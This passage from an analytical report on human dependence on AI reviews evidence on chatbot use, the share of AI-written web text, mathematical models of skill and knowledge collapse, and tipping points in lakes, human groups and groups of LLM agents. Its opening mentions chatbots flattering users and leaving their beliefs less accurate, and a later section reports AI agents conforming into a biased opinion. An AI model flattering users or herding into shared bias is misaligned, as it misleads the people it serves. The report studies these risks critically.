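All the data come from the consumer version of one chatbot, Claude. Other models flatter users more or less than Claude does, and they attract different people. The rating instructions are public, so other companies could repeat the analysis.

Anthropic acknowledges that its analysis tool, which uses a model to rate conversations, is sensitive to how a researcher words a question and that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Outside researchers who tried the tool in 2026 tested their questions on public chats first, yet some of the questions still produced misleading categories on real Claude data. In any long series, replacing the rating model could also shift the results. A company could guard against this by having every new model rate the same fixed set of conversations before it replaces the old one.

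The researchers saw only single conversations. They did not follow people afterwards or compare Claude with other sources of advice. Friends also call an ex-partner "toxic" after hearing one side of the story, and search engines also lead anxious people to rare diseases. If talks with friends carried the same potential 20 per cent of the time, switching to Claude, at 8 per cent, would be an improvement. A trial could randomly assign people with similar decisions to consult Claude, a friend or a search engine, then ask them months later whether they stood by what they did. Luettgau and colleagues did part of this in a randomised trial published in 2025, which found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being from sustained conversations with AI.

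Other evidence is more encouraging. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study for Google of 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, found that they consistently associated long-term use with gains in their own agency. But people who found chatbots unhelpful would not have become daily users, and the Claude ratings show that people can feel well served while their beliefs get less accurate. A Stanford group in Anthropic's 2026 pilot looked at what people did instead of how they felt. In nearly three-quarters of the conversations it studied, people set the direction, and they usually adapted Claude's output before using it. Tracking the share of consequential tasks in which people do this, alongside the rate of severe cases, would show whether ordinary users, not just the most vulnerable, are ceding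 their judgement.

### How much of the web AI writes

For culture, Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking the share of widely consumed content produced mainly by AI. Nobody measures this directly, but researchers can estimate how much of the text on the public web comes from AI.

The best estimate so far, from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, is that about 24 per cent of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. They ran detection software on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

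In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent of English-language pages in July 2026, whereas Visokay and colleagues put the share at 33 per cent for English-only pages a month later. Both teams used Common Crawl and the same main detector, Open Pangram.

Much of the gap may come from how they treat the detector's mistakes. Bestvater and colleagues report the share of pages it flagged. Visokay and colleagues correct for errors with a more elaborate version of this formula:

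$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{catch rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

The Pew Research Center, which published the lower estimate, reports that the detector flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them presumably false alarms. If it caught 72.5 per cent of AI pages, as it did with fully AI-written English text in Visokay and colleagues' tests, the true share would be (10 − 1)/(72.5 − 1), or about 13 per cent. The true share would be 33 per cent if the detector caught only 28 per cent of AI pages. Visokay and colleagues had a false-alarm rate of 4.5 per cent on English pages, so Pew's cut-off seems to be stricter and its detector probably misses more AI pages. Nobody knows how many more, because web pages have no reliable record of who wrote them.

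Visokay and colleagues' estimate is less certain than its narrow error range of 22.9 to 24.4 per cent suggests. Their second detector performed little better than chance on web pages, and Open Pangram detected only 36 per cent of AI text in other languages. They also had to assume how much the detectors' accuracy changed after 2021, because they could not separate that change from real growth in AI text with the data alone.

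The share is higher among new pages, since much of the web predates ChatGPT. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on 35 per cent of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date. The marketing firm Graphite found that AI's share of new English-language articles had stayed around half since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2022 that AI would generate 90 per cent of online content by 2026.

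### What people read

AI text is most common on websites that probably have the fewest readers, and pages with few readers have little cultural influence. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many important sites link to them. AI text appeared on 27.5 per cent of pages in the least connected group, which includes many small businesses and personal sites, but on 11.6 per cent of pages in the most connected group. eWeek's *AI Now Writes Half of the Internet, but Still Ranks Behind Humans* reports a similar pattern in Graphite's data, in which AI generated only 14 per cent of top-ranking Google results.

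Weighting pages by readership could greatly change AI's measured share. Suppose AI wrote 24 of 100 pages, and each of those gets ten views while each of the others gets 100. AI then accounts for 240 of 7,840 views, or about 3 per cent.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 and found that about 9 per cent were partly or fully AI-generated, most often in small local papers. At three leading national papers, opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain AI text. A low overall share can therefore mask heavier use in articles meant to shape opinion.

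Web surveys also miss much of what people read. Visokay and colleagues' figures exclude most major social media, apps and pages with under 500 characters of text. They also exclude chatbot replies, which matter more as people ask AI questions they once took to public knowledge sites. A publisher could instead measure the text it shows readers. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), an experiment on a news site, people with access to AI answers saw an average of 1,953 words, of which 126, or 6.5 per cent, came from those answers. The count includes all words displayed, whether or not people read them, but excludes any AI text within the articles.

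Even a perfect count of what people read would not show whose ideas they were reading. One politician may use AI to polish a speech that expresses their own beliefs, while another may sign an argument that the AI came up with. Jakesch and colleagues found in *Co-writing with opinionated language models affects users' views* (2023) that an AI writing assistant with a built-in opinion shifted the opinions in the finished texts. Publishers could look for this effect by asking a sample of writers to record their position before using the AI, then comparing it with the published text.

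Changes in the range of ideas may be easier to track. FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026) describes research that links the growth of AI text to less variety in meaning and a more positive tone. If thousands of writers with different views publish increasingly similar arguments, something other than their own judgement is probably shaping the text, though they may also be copying one another.

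## Mathematical models that predict a collapse of skill or knowledge

Measurements of skill, judgement and AI-written text describe the present, not what will happen if AI keeps improving and people keep handing over work to it. Four mathematical models from 2026 address that question, and each has a tipping point past which human skill or shared knowledge collapses. The tipping points follow from assumptions about how people respond to AI, and nobody has measured those responses well enough to say whether a collapse would happen or at what point it would begin.

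### How skill and delegation feed on each other

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe a population with two quantities that each run from 0 to 1. Human capability $H$ is how skilled people are without AI, and delegation $D$ is the share of tasks they hand to it. AI capability $K$ is fixed. If everyone faces the same average level of delegation, the two quantities change as follows:

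$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D$$

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \gamma (K-H)\,D(1-D) + \delta D^2(1-D)$$

The first equation includes both learning and forgetting. People learn only from the tasks they still do, so the learning term contains $1-D$. Learning is slow for beginners, who have little to build on, and for experts, who have little left to learn. The small number $\varepsilon$ allows people who have lost all their skill to start learning again. Forgetting speeds up as people delegate more.

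In the second equation, people delegate more whenever the AI is better than they are ($K$ exceeds $H$), and the last term adds social pressure from others who already delegate. Together the equations form a loop in which people who lose skill find the AI more attractive by comparison, so they delegate more, practise less and lose more skill.

For any $K$ below 1, the population can settle in either of two stable states: full skill with no delegation, or no skill with full delegation. A dividing line separates the starting points that lead to each. It passes through a saddle point, an equilibrium from which a small push can send the population towards either state. When $K$ reaches 1, the skilled state stops being stable, leaving only the dependent one.

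A simplified case shows where the saddle lies. Leave out social pressure and relearning from zero, and write $a$ for the learning rate and $b$ for the forgetting rate. Delegation then stops changing when $H = K$. Skill stops changing when learning equals forgetting:

$$a(1-K)(1-D) = bD \quad\Rightarrow\quad D = \frac{a(1-K)}{a(1-K)+b}$$

If people forget half as fast as they learn, so that $b$ is half of $a$, the saddle moves like this as AI improves:

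| AI capability $K$ | Calculation | Critical delegation $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 / 0.70 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 / 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 / 0.55 | 0.09 |

These values apply to people exactly as skilled as the AI. People more skilled than the AI can delegate more without starting a collapse, and people less skilled than it have to delegate less. Delegating 20 per cent of tasks is safe for people who match an AI at $K = 0.8$ but starts a collapse among people who match one at $K = 0.9$, even though the second group is more skilled.

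A fixed level of delegation would therefore not remain a safe warning level as AI improved. If people watched for delegation to reach 29 per cent while AI improved from 0.8 to 0.9, they could pass the critical point long before the warning came. But if a regulator enforced a ceiling of 29 per cent, skill in the simplified case would settle at 0.80 however good the AI became, because falling skill could no longer lead to more delegation. People would constantly want to delegate more, though, and skill would start to fall if the ceiling were lifted.

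### A threshold that depends on where the simulation starts

Park and colleagues' main result is a critical AI capability ($K$) of about 0.85, from a simulation of 100 people over 200 time steps. The simulation includes random variation in people's skill and delegation, and the AI fails in 5 per cent of the steps. Average final skill is above 0.80 when $K$ is below 0.80, but it is 0.59 at $K = 0.85$, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95.

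In the equations without random shocks, the skilled state remains stable until $K$ reaches 1. The main text attributes the earlier drop at 0.85 to shocks that push individuals across the dividing line. The supplement contradicts this by reporting the 0.85 threshold in the equations without shocks.

The starting point could explain both. Every run begins with skill near 0.8 and delegation near 0.1, and as $K$ rises, the dividing line eventually moves past that point. In the simplified case, with no random shocks and the paper's baseline rates for learning, forgetting and adoption (0.05, 0.03 and 0.5), a population that starts there regains full skill at $K = 0.85$ and loses it at $K = 0.90$. A population that starts with skill of 0.95 and delegation of 0.02 keeps its skill even at $K = 0.95$. The threshold near 0.85 therefore depends heavily on a starting point the researchers chose rather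 than measured. They also report that the threshold falls as AI covers a wider scope of tasks, but scope appears in neither equation.

Park and colleagues relate $K$ to real systems by averaging the ratio of an AI's score to an expert's on four tests, which cover general knowledge, coding, medicine and law. GPT-3.5 gets 0.57, GPT-4 gets 0.86 and GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, gets 0.96. By this measure, AI crossed the threshold in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. A lower estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result would reduce its average to 0.83 and move the crossing to May 2024, when GPT-4o came out.

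Nobody has recorded a general collapse of skill since then, but this does not refute the model, because its time steps have no fixed length in months or years. Without a date, the prediction is of little use for setting a limit. Exam scores are also a doubtful measure of how well AI does a whole job. The ratios cannot exceed 1, and two of GPT-4.1's four were already 1. Taken literally, an average of 1 would mean that no level of delegation is safe.

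The claim of near-irreversible loss is weaker than it looks too. According to the supplement, people with no skill would need about 2,000 time units to get back to half of full skill after AI disappeared. The paper's own equation, with the same rates, gives a much shorter time:

$$t = \frac{1}{\alpha(1+\varepsilon)} \ln\frac{0.5+\varepsilon}{0.5\,\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{0.0505}\ln 102 \approx 92$$

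That is less than half the length of one simulation run. The model does show hysteresis while AI remains available. If $K$ went back from 0.9 to 0.8, people with no skill would still find the AI better than themselves and would keep delegating everything.

In the simulation, regular practice reduces the loss of skill but does not prevent it. At $K = 0.9$, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raises final skill from 0.16 to 0.31. This increase is the "92% more capability" in the paper's abstract, but people still end with less than a third of full skill.

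### What the real data can support

Park and colleagues estimated forgetting rates from studies of students, doctors, drivers and pilots, using one measured loss for each. For the Polish colonoscopy study, a relative fall of 21 per cent over 12 weeks gives $-\ln(0.79)/12$, or about 0.02 a week. One adjustable rate can always match one data point exactly, and very different curves could pass through the same 21 per cent loss at 12 weeks:

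| Assumed shape | Loss after a year |
|---|---|
| Constant forgetting rate, as in the model | 64% |
| Straight line | 91% |
| Temporary dip that levels off | 21% |

The Norwegian colonoscopy study, which found no significant loss, would give a rate close to zero.

The other three figures are not direct measurements of lost skill. For pilots, the paper treats a 38 per cent failure rate on a task as a 38 per cent loss of skill. For drivers, it converts a correlation between satnav use and spatial memory into a 30 per cent decline. For students, it uses a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which those who had used GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower than a control group, and it counts this failure to learn as forgetting. In the same trial, a version of the AI that gave hints instead of answers removed the deficit.

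The largest test uses 102 mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, covering 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model accounts for 94.6 per cent of the variation with three parameters. Rival models fit slightly better but need 16 or 30 parameters, so a standard statistical penalty for complexity favours the simpler one.

This result is less impressive than it sounds. The model's three parameters are the same for every country, so they cannot explain why Finnish pupils scored far above Indonesian ones despite Finland's much higher internet use, which is harmful in the model. The model presumably starts each country from its own first score, so much of the fit would come from long-standing differences between countries. The average score across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell by 11 points in the 15 years to 2018 and by another 17 in the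 next four, which included the pandemic school closures.

The PISA data also can't show the effects of generative AI, because pupils sat the 2022 tests before ChatGPT came out. Park and colleagues use internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, although a pupil with a smartphone may still do algebra by hand. Most importantly, they feed the adoption figures into the first equation and do not use the second, so the fit leaves out how delegation responds to skill, the feedback that creates the two stable states. They describe the threshold as a hypothesis and accept that current evidence supports the forgetting rates but not the predicted collapse.

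### Where the cliff comes from

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, prove what that second equation contributes, using a similar model. When the share of delegated tasks $p$ is fixed, skill settles at a single level:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{1-p}{1-p+\Delta p}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the strength of skill decay. If $\Delta$ is 2, skill is 0.82 when people delegate 10 per cent of tasks, 0.54 at 30 per cent, and 0.33 at 50 per cent. Skill falls steadily as delegation rises, and people who take tasks back regain it.

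The cliff appears when people adjust how much they delegate by comparing their own results with the AI's. The model then has a skilled state and a dependent state, and better AI moves the line between them so that more people end up dependent. People who overestimate the AI are also more likely to become dependent.

Huang and Vishnoi tested, mostly in simulations, whether the pattern held under different assumptions. It persisted when AI performance varied between tasks and when people had several skills. If people learn from the AI's answers, they keep some skill even in the dependent state. For example, when this learning is half as strong as the decay, their skill stays at a third of the AI's level.

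The model also predicts that people who start out less skilled than the AI may at first do better with it than they would have done without it, but later do worse. A better AI can make the early advantage last longer, so a company's output could improve for years while its staff moved towards dependence on AI.

A cliff can have a different cause. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models the ability to cope with unfamiliar problems, such as a firm's ability to change methods when its market changes. People maintain this capacity $z$ by exploring: diagnosing problems, trying alternatives and discarding bad ones. If $s$ is the amount of exploration,

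$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \eta\, s\, z^{\gamma}(1-z) - \rho(1-s)z$$

The first term is rebuilding and the second is decay. The exponent $\gamma$ determines how much rebuilding depends on the remaining capacity. When capacity is already low, halving it cuts the rate of rebuilding to about half if $\gamma$ is 1 and about a quarter if $\gamma$ is 2. Battu assumes that $\gamma$ is greater than 1, because a team with few mentors and little experience left gets less out of each hour of practice.

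In Battu's illustration, exploration falls from 0.85 without AI to 0.25 with full use. With the other settings unchanged, the highest level of capacity that can last depends heavily on $\gamma$:

| AI use | Lasting capacity if $\gamma = 1$ | Lasting capacity if $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 60% | 0.74 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0 |

The sharp drop at about 58 per cent appears only in the last column. Even there, capacity recovers if the AI is removed before capacity falls below about 5 per cent. The direction of the effect is also an assumption. An AI that first asks users for their own diagnosis, or offers several hypotheses to test, could increase exploration, and capacity would then rise with AI use.

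### When a community stops learning

People can also lose knowledge they share. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A good decision requires both. In the paper's model, knowledge of the particular case is useless without general knowledge.

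People usually acquire general knowledge and facts about their own case together. An engineer who tracks down a rare bug repairs their own system and may also post the solution on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, where it mostly benefits other people. If an AI agent fixes the bug, the engineer has less reason to investigate it, and the community loses the explanation. General knowledge also goes out of date as diseases and technologies change, so a community that stops adding to it will gradually lose it. With less general knowledge, people can do less with facts about their own case, which gives them even less reason to learn.

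Whether this ends in a collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how strongly people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. A tipping point exists only if the elasticity is above 4. At 4, a 10 per cent fall in the reward reduces effort by about 34 per cent, compared with 10 per cent at an elasticity of 1.

The threshold of $e = 4$, where $e$ is the elasticity of effort with respect to its reward, comes from the case where the stock of general knowledge $X$ is very small. The reward for effort is then proportional to $\sqrt{X}$, so people's effort is proportional to $X^{e/2}$. Replacing the knowledge that goes out of date takes effort proportional to $X^2$. As $X$ approaches zero, people therefore do too little to maintain the stock if $e > 4$.

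Below this value of 4, the stock of knowledge shrinks steadily as AI becomes more accurate, without a sudden collapse. Above it, the community needs a minimum stock to avoid a downward spiral. More accurate AI raises that minimum and lowers the stock that the community can sustain, until the two are equal. Beyond that accuracy, knowledge collapses however large the initial stock. The value of 4 is specific to this model. For example, it becomes 2 in a variant where public contributions shrink with the square of effort.

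Acemoglu and colleagues propose holding AI accuracy below the collapse point by adding noise to the AI's recommendations. If knowledge has already fallen too far, regulators would first suppress the recommendations completely until it recovered. A summary by the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes this as a temporary moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap. When a community is very good at pooling knowledge and a tipping point exists, the best cap is at least 80 per cent of the accuracy at which collapse begins. Regulators would need to know where that threshold is to set the cap. The paper also suggests improving how people share what they learn, through open archives or professional networks. This always improves welfare in the model and does not require knowing the threshold.

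### What Stack Overflow and Wikipedia show

The evidence for the first part of this argument comes mainly from Stack Overflow and Wikipedia. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, 2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Liang Lyu and colleagues found that people read and wrote Wikipedia articles less on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

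*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that people may have moved their reasoning elsewhere, such as to private chats or company wikis. Knowledge in a private chat is lost to the public, but staff can still use a company wiki. If most of the missing questions were repeats of old ones, little knowledge disappeared.

The fall is not enough to calculate the elasticity either, because nobody has measured how far the reward fell. Effort would drop by a quarter if the reward fell by 7 per cent and the elasticity were 4, or if the reward fell by 25 per cent and the elasticity were 1.

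This gap is the most damaging of the five criticisms in Kallel and El Louadi's July appraisal of the model. They expect elasticity to vary widely between occupations, since doctors and engineers have licences, reputations and legal liability to protect. They suggest measuring it by comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different times and counting their public contributions. However, they define elasticity as the response to AI accuracy, while the critical value of 4 concerns the response to the reward for effort. The resulting measurements would need converting before anyone could compare them with 4.

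They also object that AI can produce general knowledge, as AlphaFold did by predicting protein structures. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipate this in an extension that adds a steady flow of knowledge made by AI. The collapse then ends at a low level of knowledge instead of zero, though more accurate advice still reduces the stock of knowledge. But the extension keeps the flow constant as AI improves. If better AI also made more discoveries, shared knowledge could grow even while people contributed less.

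Another criticism is that the model includes only two fixed kinds of knowledge and leaves out new skills, such as judging an AI's output. This is true, but nobody has shown that such skills replace what people lose. The appeal to history is weaker. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warned that writing would weaken memory, and later critics had similar fears about printing. Those technologies stored and spread human reasoning, whereas AI can do the reasoning itself, as Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge.

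Finally, the critics object to the remedy because no company wants to make its product less accurate, and countries that lead in AI have little reason to agree to a cap. The critics would rather strengthen universities, professional bodies and open archives, which is also the part of the proposal that does not depend on the elasticity.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, adds that the model has no overlapping generations and argues that including them would change its conclusions about stability. If older people taught younger ones directly, some knowledge could survive a period when few people contributed to public archives.

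### Telling a cliff from a steady decline

All four models predict losses when AI replaces practice or learning. They predict a cliff only under further assumptions:

| Assumption behind the cliff | Prediction without it | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| People delegate more as AI outperforms them | One stable level of skill for each level of delegation | Skill after AI use, but not skill and delegation together over long periods |
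| Lost capacity gets disproportionately harder to rebuild | Steady decline | Nothing that gives the exponent $\gamma$ |
| Effort falls very sharply when its reward falls | A single stock of knowledge that shrinks steadily | Less activity on public websites, but not the elasticity |

The first assumption is the most plausible, since people have an obvious reason to use whatever works better. The strength of this tendency is still unknown. Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate it from repeated tasks, using random tests without AI to track skill, but illustrate the method with invented data.

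Battu proposes testing for a sudden collapse in skill by comparing groups that reach the same level of AI use by different routes. This is a better test than tracking skill as AI use rises, because a steady decline can look the same as the lead-up to a collapse. For example, one group of programmers could go from using AI for none of their tasks to 30 per cent, while another spends a year at 80 per cent and then comes down to 30. Their unassisted scores should converge if skill depends only on current AI use, but stay apart if there is a threshold for collapse and the second group has crossed it.

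The experiment needs one addition. Holding everyone at 30 per cent would cut the link from skill to delegation, so a cliff caused by that link would disappear. After the year of different AI use, half of each group should stay at 30 per cent while the other half chooses freely. The results would separate three explanations:

| Skill gap when AI use is fixed | Skill gap when people choose | Best explanation |
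|---|---|---|
| Closes | Closes | Steady, reversible decline |
| Closes | Persists | Feedback between skill and delegation |
| Persists | Persists | Lost skill is disproportionately hard to rebuild |

Researchers would have to test people several times, because slow recovery can look like permanent loss. A gap that shrinks from 20 points to 10 after six months and to 5 after a year is closing. Habit could also keep a gap open among people who choose freely whether to delegate. Giving some of them a refresher course would help show whether it does. If those who regain their skill then delegate less, their lack of skill was leading them to delegate. If they delegate as much as before, habit is the more likely cause.

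To test whether shared knowledge collapses, researchers would have to compare whole communities, such as programming languages with separate forums, over several years, because individuals in a single experiment would all draw on the same public stock of knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi would look for worse AI advice where public knowledge has declined. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, however, the advice stays accurate but people lose the ability to use it. A closer test of their model would give people in each community equally accurate advice and measure whether their decisions get worse as the shared stock declines.

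## Evidence on tipping points in ecosystems and societies

The models of skill collapse get their tipping points from assumptions about how people respond to AI. Ecologists and social scientists have looked for tipping points in real systems. Some lakes have them, but the largest search across ecosystems found hardly any. In laboratory experiments, groups of people tip reliably under some conditions and not at all under others.

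### What counts as proof

To establish that a system has a tipping point, ecologists look for hysteresis and for two stable states under the same conditions. A sudden collapse alone does not prove it. For example, a lake may turn cloudy overnight because a factory spilled waste into it, then clear once the waste has gone.

Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands shows hysteresis. Its underwater plants largely disappeared as phosphorus rose in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The authorities then cut the pollution, but the lake cleared only in the 1990s, after phosphorus had fallen well below the level at which the water had turned cloudy.

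In other shallow lakes, managers have tested for two stable states by netting most of the bream and roach, which stir up mud and eat the tiny animals that graze on algae. Many of these lakes cleared even though the phosphorus remained. If the clear state were stable, it should have lasted, but *Lake restoration* (Søndergaard and colleagues, 2007) reviewed more than 70 projects in Denmark and the Netherlands and found that lakes often turned cloudy again within ten years.

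Even this textbook case is less general than it looks. *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns in shallow lake chlorophyll-a* (Davidson and colleagues, 2023) examined 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States and found no sign that lakes with similar nutrient levels split into a clear group and a cloudy one. Some lakes do tip, but it isn't safe to assume that a particular lake will.

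### A search through 4,601 measurements

The ecologist Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues made the broadest search in *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (2020). They collected 4,601 measurements, mostly from field experiments, of how ecosystems respond to pressures such as warming, fertiliser and the loss of species. Each measurement compares a disturbed site with an undisturbed one:

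$$\text{response} = \ln\frac{\text{value at the disturbed site}}{\text{value at the undisturbed site}}$$

If a fertilised plot grows 200 grams of plants and an unfertilised one grows 100, the response is ln 2, or about 0.69. A response of 0 means no effect.

The measurements formed 36 datasets, and the team ran three tests on each. If ecosystems have thresholds at somewhat different pressures, only some will have crossed theirs at medium pressure, so the responses there should spread out and might even form two clusters.

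| Test | What a positive result suggests | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Do responses change as pressure rises? | Some effect, gradual or sudden | 23 of 36 |
| Does the spread of responses change? | Some ecosystems may have crossed a threshold | 8 of 36 |
| Do responses form separate clusters? | Ecosystems have two alternative states | 0 of 36 |

Five of the eight positive results in the second test are weak evidence for thresholds. The spread narrowed in two of these datasets, and in the other three it widened only under the most extreme pressure. The remaining three datasets, on the effects of land use on mammals, warming on corals, and fertiliser on microbial respiration, fit a threshold.

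Even the weakest pressures sometimes changed an ecosystem more than fivefold. Ian Donohue, who worked on the study, told the University of Oldenburg that ecologists should abandon the idea of a safe operating space within planetary boundaries because it wrongly implies that small pressures do no harm.

Other ecologists objected that the method could miss real thresholds by pooling cases that tip at different points. Suppose ten government departments each abruptly lose the ability to work without AI, the first when it has delegated 5 per cent of its work, the second at 15 per cent, and so on up to 95 per cent. As delegation rises in all ten, they lose this ability one at a time, so the national average shows a steady decline even though each department's loss was abrupt.

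Hillebrand's team had found the same weakness when it tested its methods on simulated data. The methods detected thresholds well in clean data, but moderate noise hid them, so the study cannot show that thresholds are rare in nature. The team replied that thresholds exist but are hard to use. A long list of published cases does not show how common thresholds are, since researchers who find none may struggle to publish the result. A threshold is also a poor basis for a rule if nobody can tell how close an ecosystem is to it.

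*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, 2012) describes an experiment in which players contributed money to avert a shared loss. Players who knew exactly where the threshold lay nearly always cooperated to avoid it. When they were unsure of its location, cooperation collapsed, because each player could gamble that the group was still safe. This is evidence against the objectors' further argument that a threshold in an uncertain place can still encourage caution. If AI companies behave the same way, a warning that a tipping point lies somewhere ahead will do little to slow them down.

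### How a quarter of a group changed its convention

The best-known experiment on social tipping found a threshold of about 25 per cent. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants met a random partner, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Each participant gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents otherwise (*Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, 2018).

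Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then had a committed minority of confederates insist on a different one. In the five groups where this minority made up less than 25 per cent of the group, an average of only 6 per cent of the other participants were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where it made up between 25 and 31 per cent, most of the others switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

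The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent, so the threshold in these groups probably lay in between. Centola and colleagues did not expect the same threshold everywhere. In their model, people use whichever name they have seen most often in recent rounds, and the threshold rises with the number of rounds they remember, from about 24 per cent for 12 rounds to 40 per cent for 100. If people like the new name twice as much as the old one, a minority of less than 10 per cent is enough.

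Other estimates vary just as widely. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports published figures of 3.5 to 40 per cent from settings as different as political protest and women's representation.

The result does not transfer directly to institutions. Participants in the experiment did not care which name the face was given, and none had authority over another. A ministry has laws, budgets and a chain of command, so one minister can overturn a practice that everybody else follows, while even a large majority of clerks may be unable to. The 25 per cent is also a share of committed people, not of tasks or decisions, so it gives no reason to cap delegation to AI at 25 per cent.

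### Thresholds that move with incentives

*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) tested whether groups abandon a norm that has become harmful. The experiment divided 1,020 students into 54 societies, most with 20 members. Everyone began with a reason to choose blue over green, and anyone whose choice didn't match their partner's paid a penalty. The rewards then gradually changed until everyone would have been better off if the whole group had switched to green.

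In their model, the tipping threshold is the share of people who must switch before others gain by following:

$$\text{threshold} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{b}{p}\right)$$

Here $b$ is the benefit of choosing one's preferred colour and $p$ is the largest penalty for a mismatch. If the benefit is 4 and the penalty is 10, the threshold is 30 per cent. Raising the penalty to 20 increases the threshold to 40 per cent.

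| Condition | Threshold | Societies that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Higher benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Baseline, plus a poll of what people prefer | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |

The first three conditions support the idea that tipping depends on a threshold. The poll changed nobody's payments but let people see that others wanted change too, so its effect shows that the threshold alone does not determine the outcome. The last condition is the most worrying for gradual disempowerment, because participants who could choose how harshly to punish nonconformity kept the penalties so high that most societies stayed with a norm that left everyone worse off.

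The same thing could happen with AI. Most managers might prefer to keep more decisions with people, but delegate them to AI because they expect to lose customers if they are the only ones who don't. An anonymous poll of managers would cost little and might show that many of them want a common limit. We cannot infer from the experiment what share would be enough, because nobody knows the real values of $b$ and $p$.

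Group loyalty can stop tipping. *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention* (Ehret, Constantino and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar game played by groups of American Democrats or Republicans around the 2020 election. Once a group had settled on one of two options, the researchers paid some of its members to change. The change spread widely to members who had not been paid when the options were the symbols @ and #. When the options were pictures of a triumphant Biden and a triumphant Trump, no more people changed than had been paid to, and the group went on disagreeing at a cost to its members. If attitudes to AI become a sign of party loyalty, a figure from an experiment with neutral options would be a poor guide to how they change.

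### Tipping among AI agents

Groups of AI agents can also tip, and their thresholds vary even more than those of human groups. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeated the naming game with groups of 24 to 48 agents. The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and which name the group was using. Agents running on one version of Llama abandoned one convention without any committed agents.

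In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested for hysteresis. They asked 50 agents, one at a time, to choose between two opinions after seeing what the others had chosen. On one question about gender, the researchers added 35 stubborn agents that always gave the less favoured answer. The group adopted that answer and kept it after the stubborn agents were removed. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 stubborn agents produced no lasting change.

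A simple formula accounts for the difference. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion is

$$P = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh[\beta(m+h)]\right)$$

where $m$ is the group's current balance of opinion, from −1 (all for the second opinion) to 1 (all for the first). The strength of conformity is $\beta$, and $h$ is the model's own bias towards the first opinion. With $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.1$, the group can settle with about 99 per cent of agents holding the first opinion or with only about 3 per cent holding it. With a bias of 0.3, only the first of these outcomes is stable. Strong conformity therefore creates a tipping point only if the bias is weak enough.

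This is better evidence of tipping than most studies of human societies can offer, because the researchers could reset the group and repeat the experiment. Unlike people in most workplaces, the agents had no memory of earlier rounds and saw everybody's opinion. But an organisation that lets many copies of one model advise each other could run the same test before relying on them.

### When a social norm does not tip

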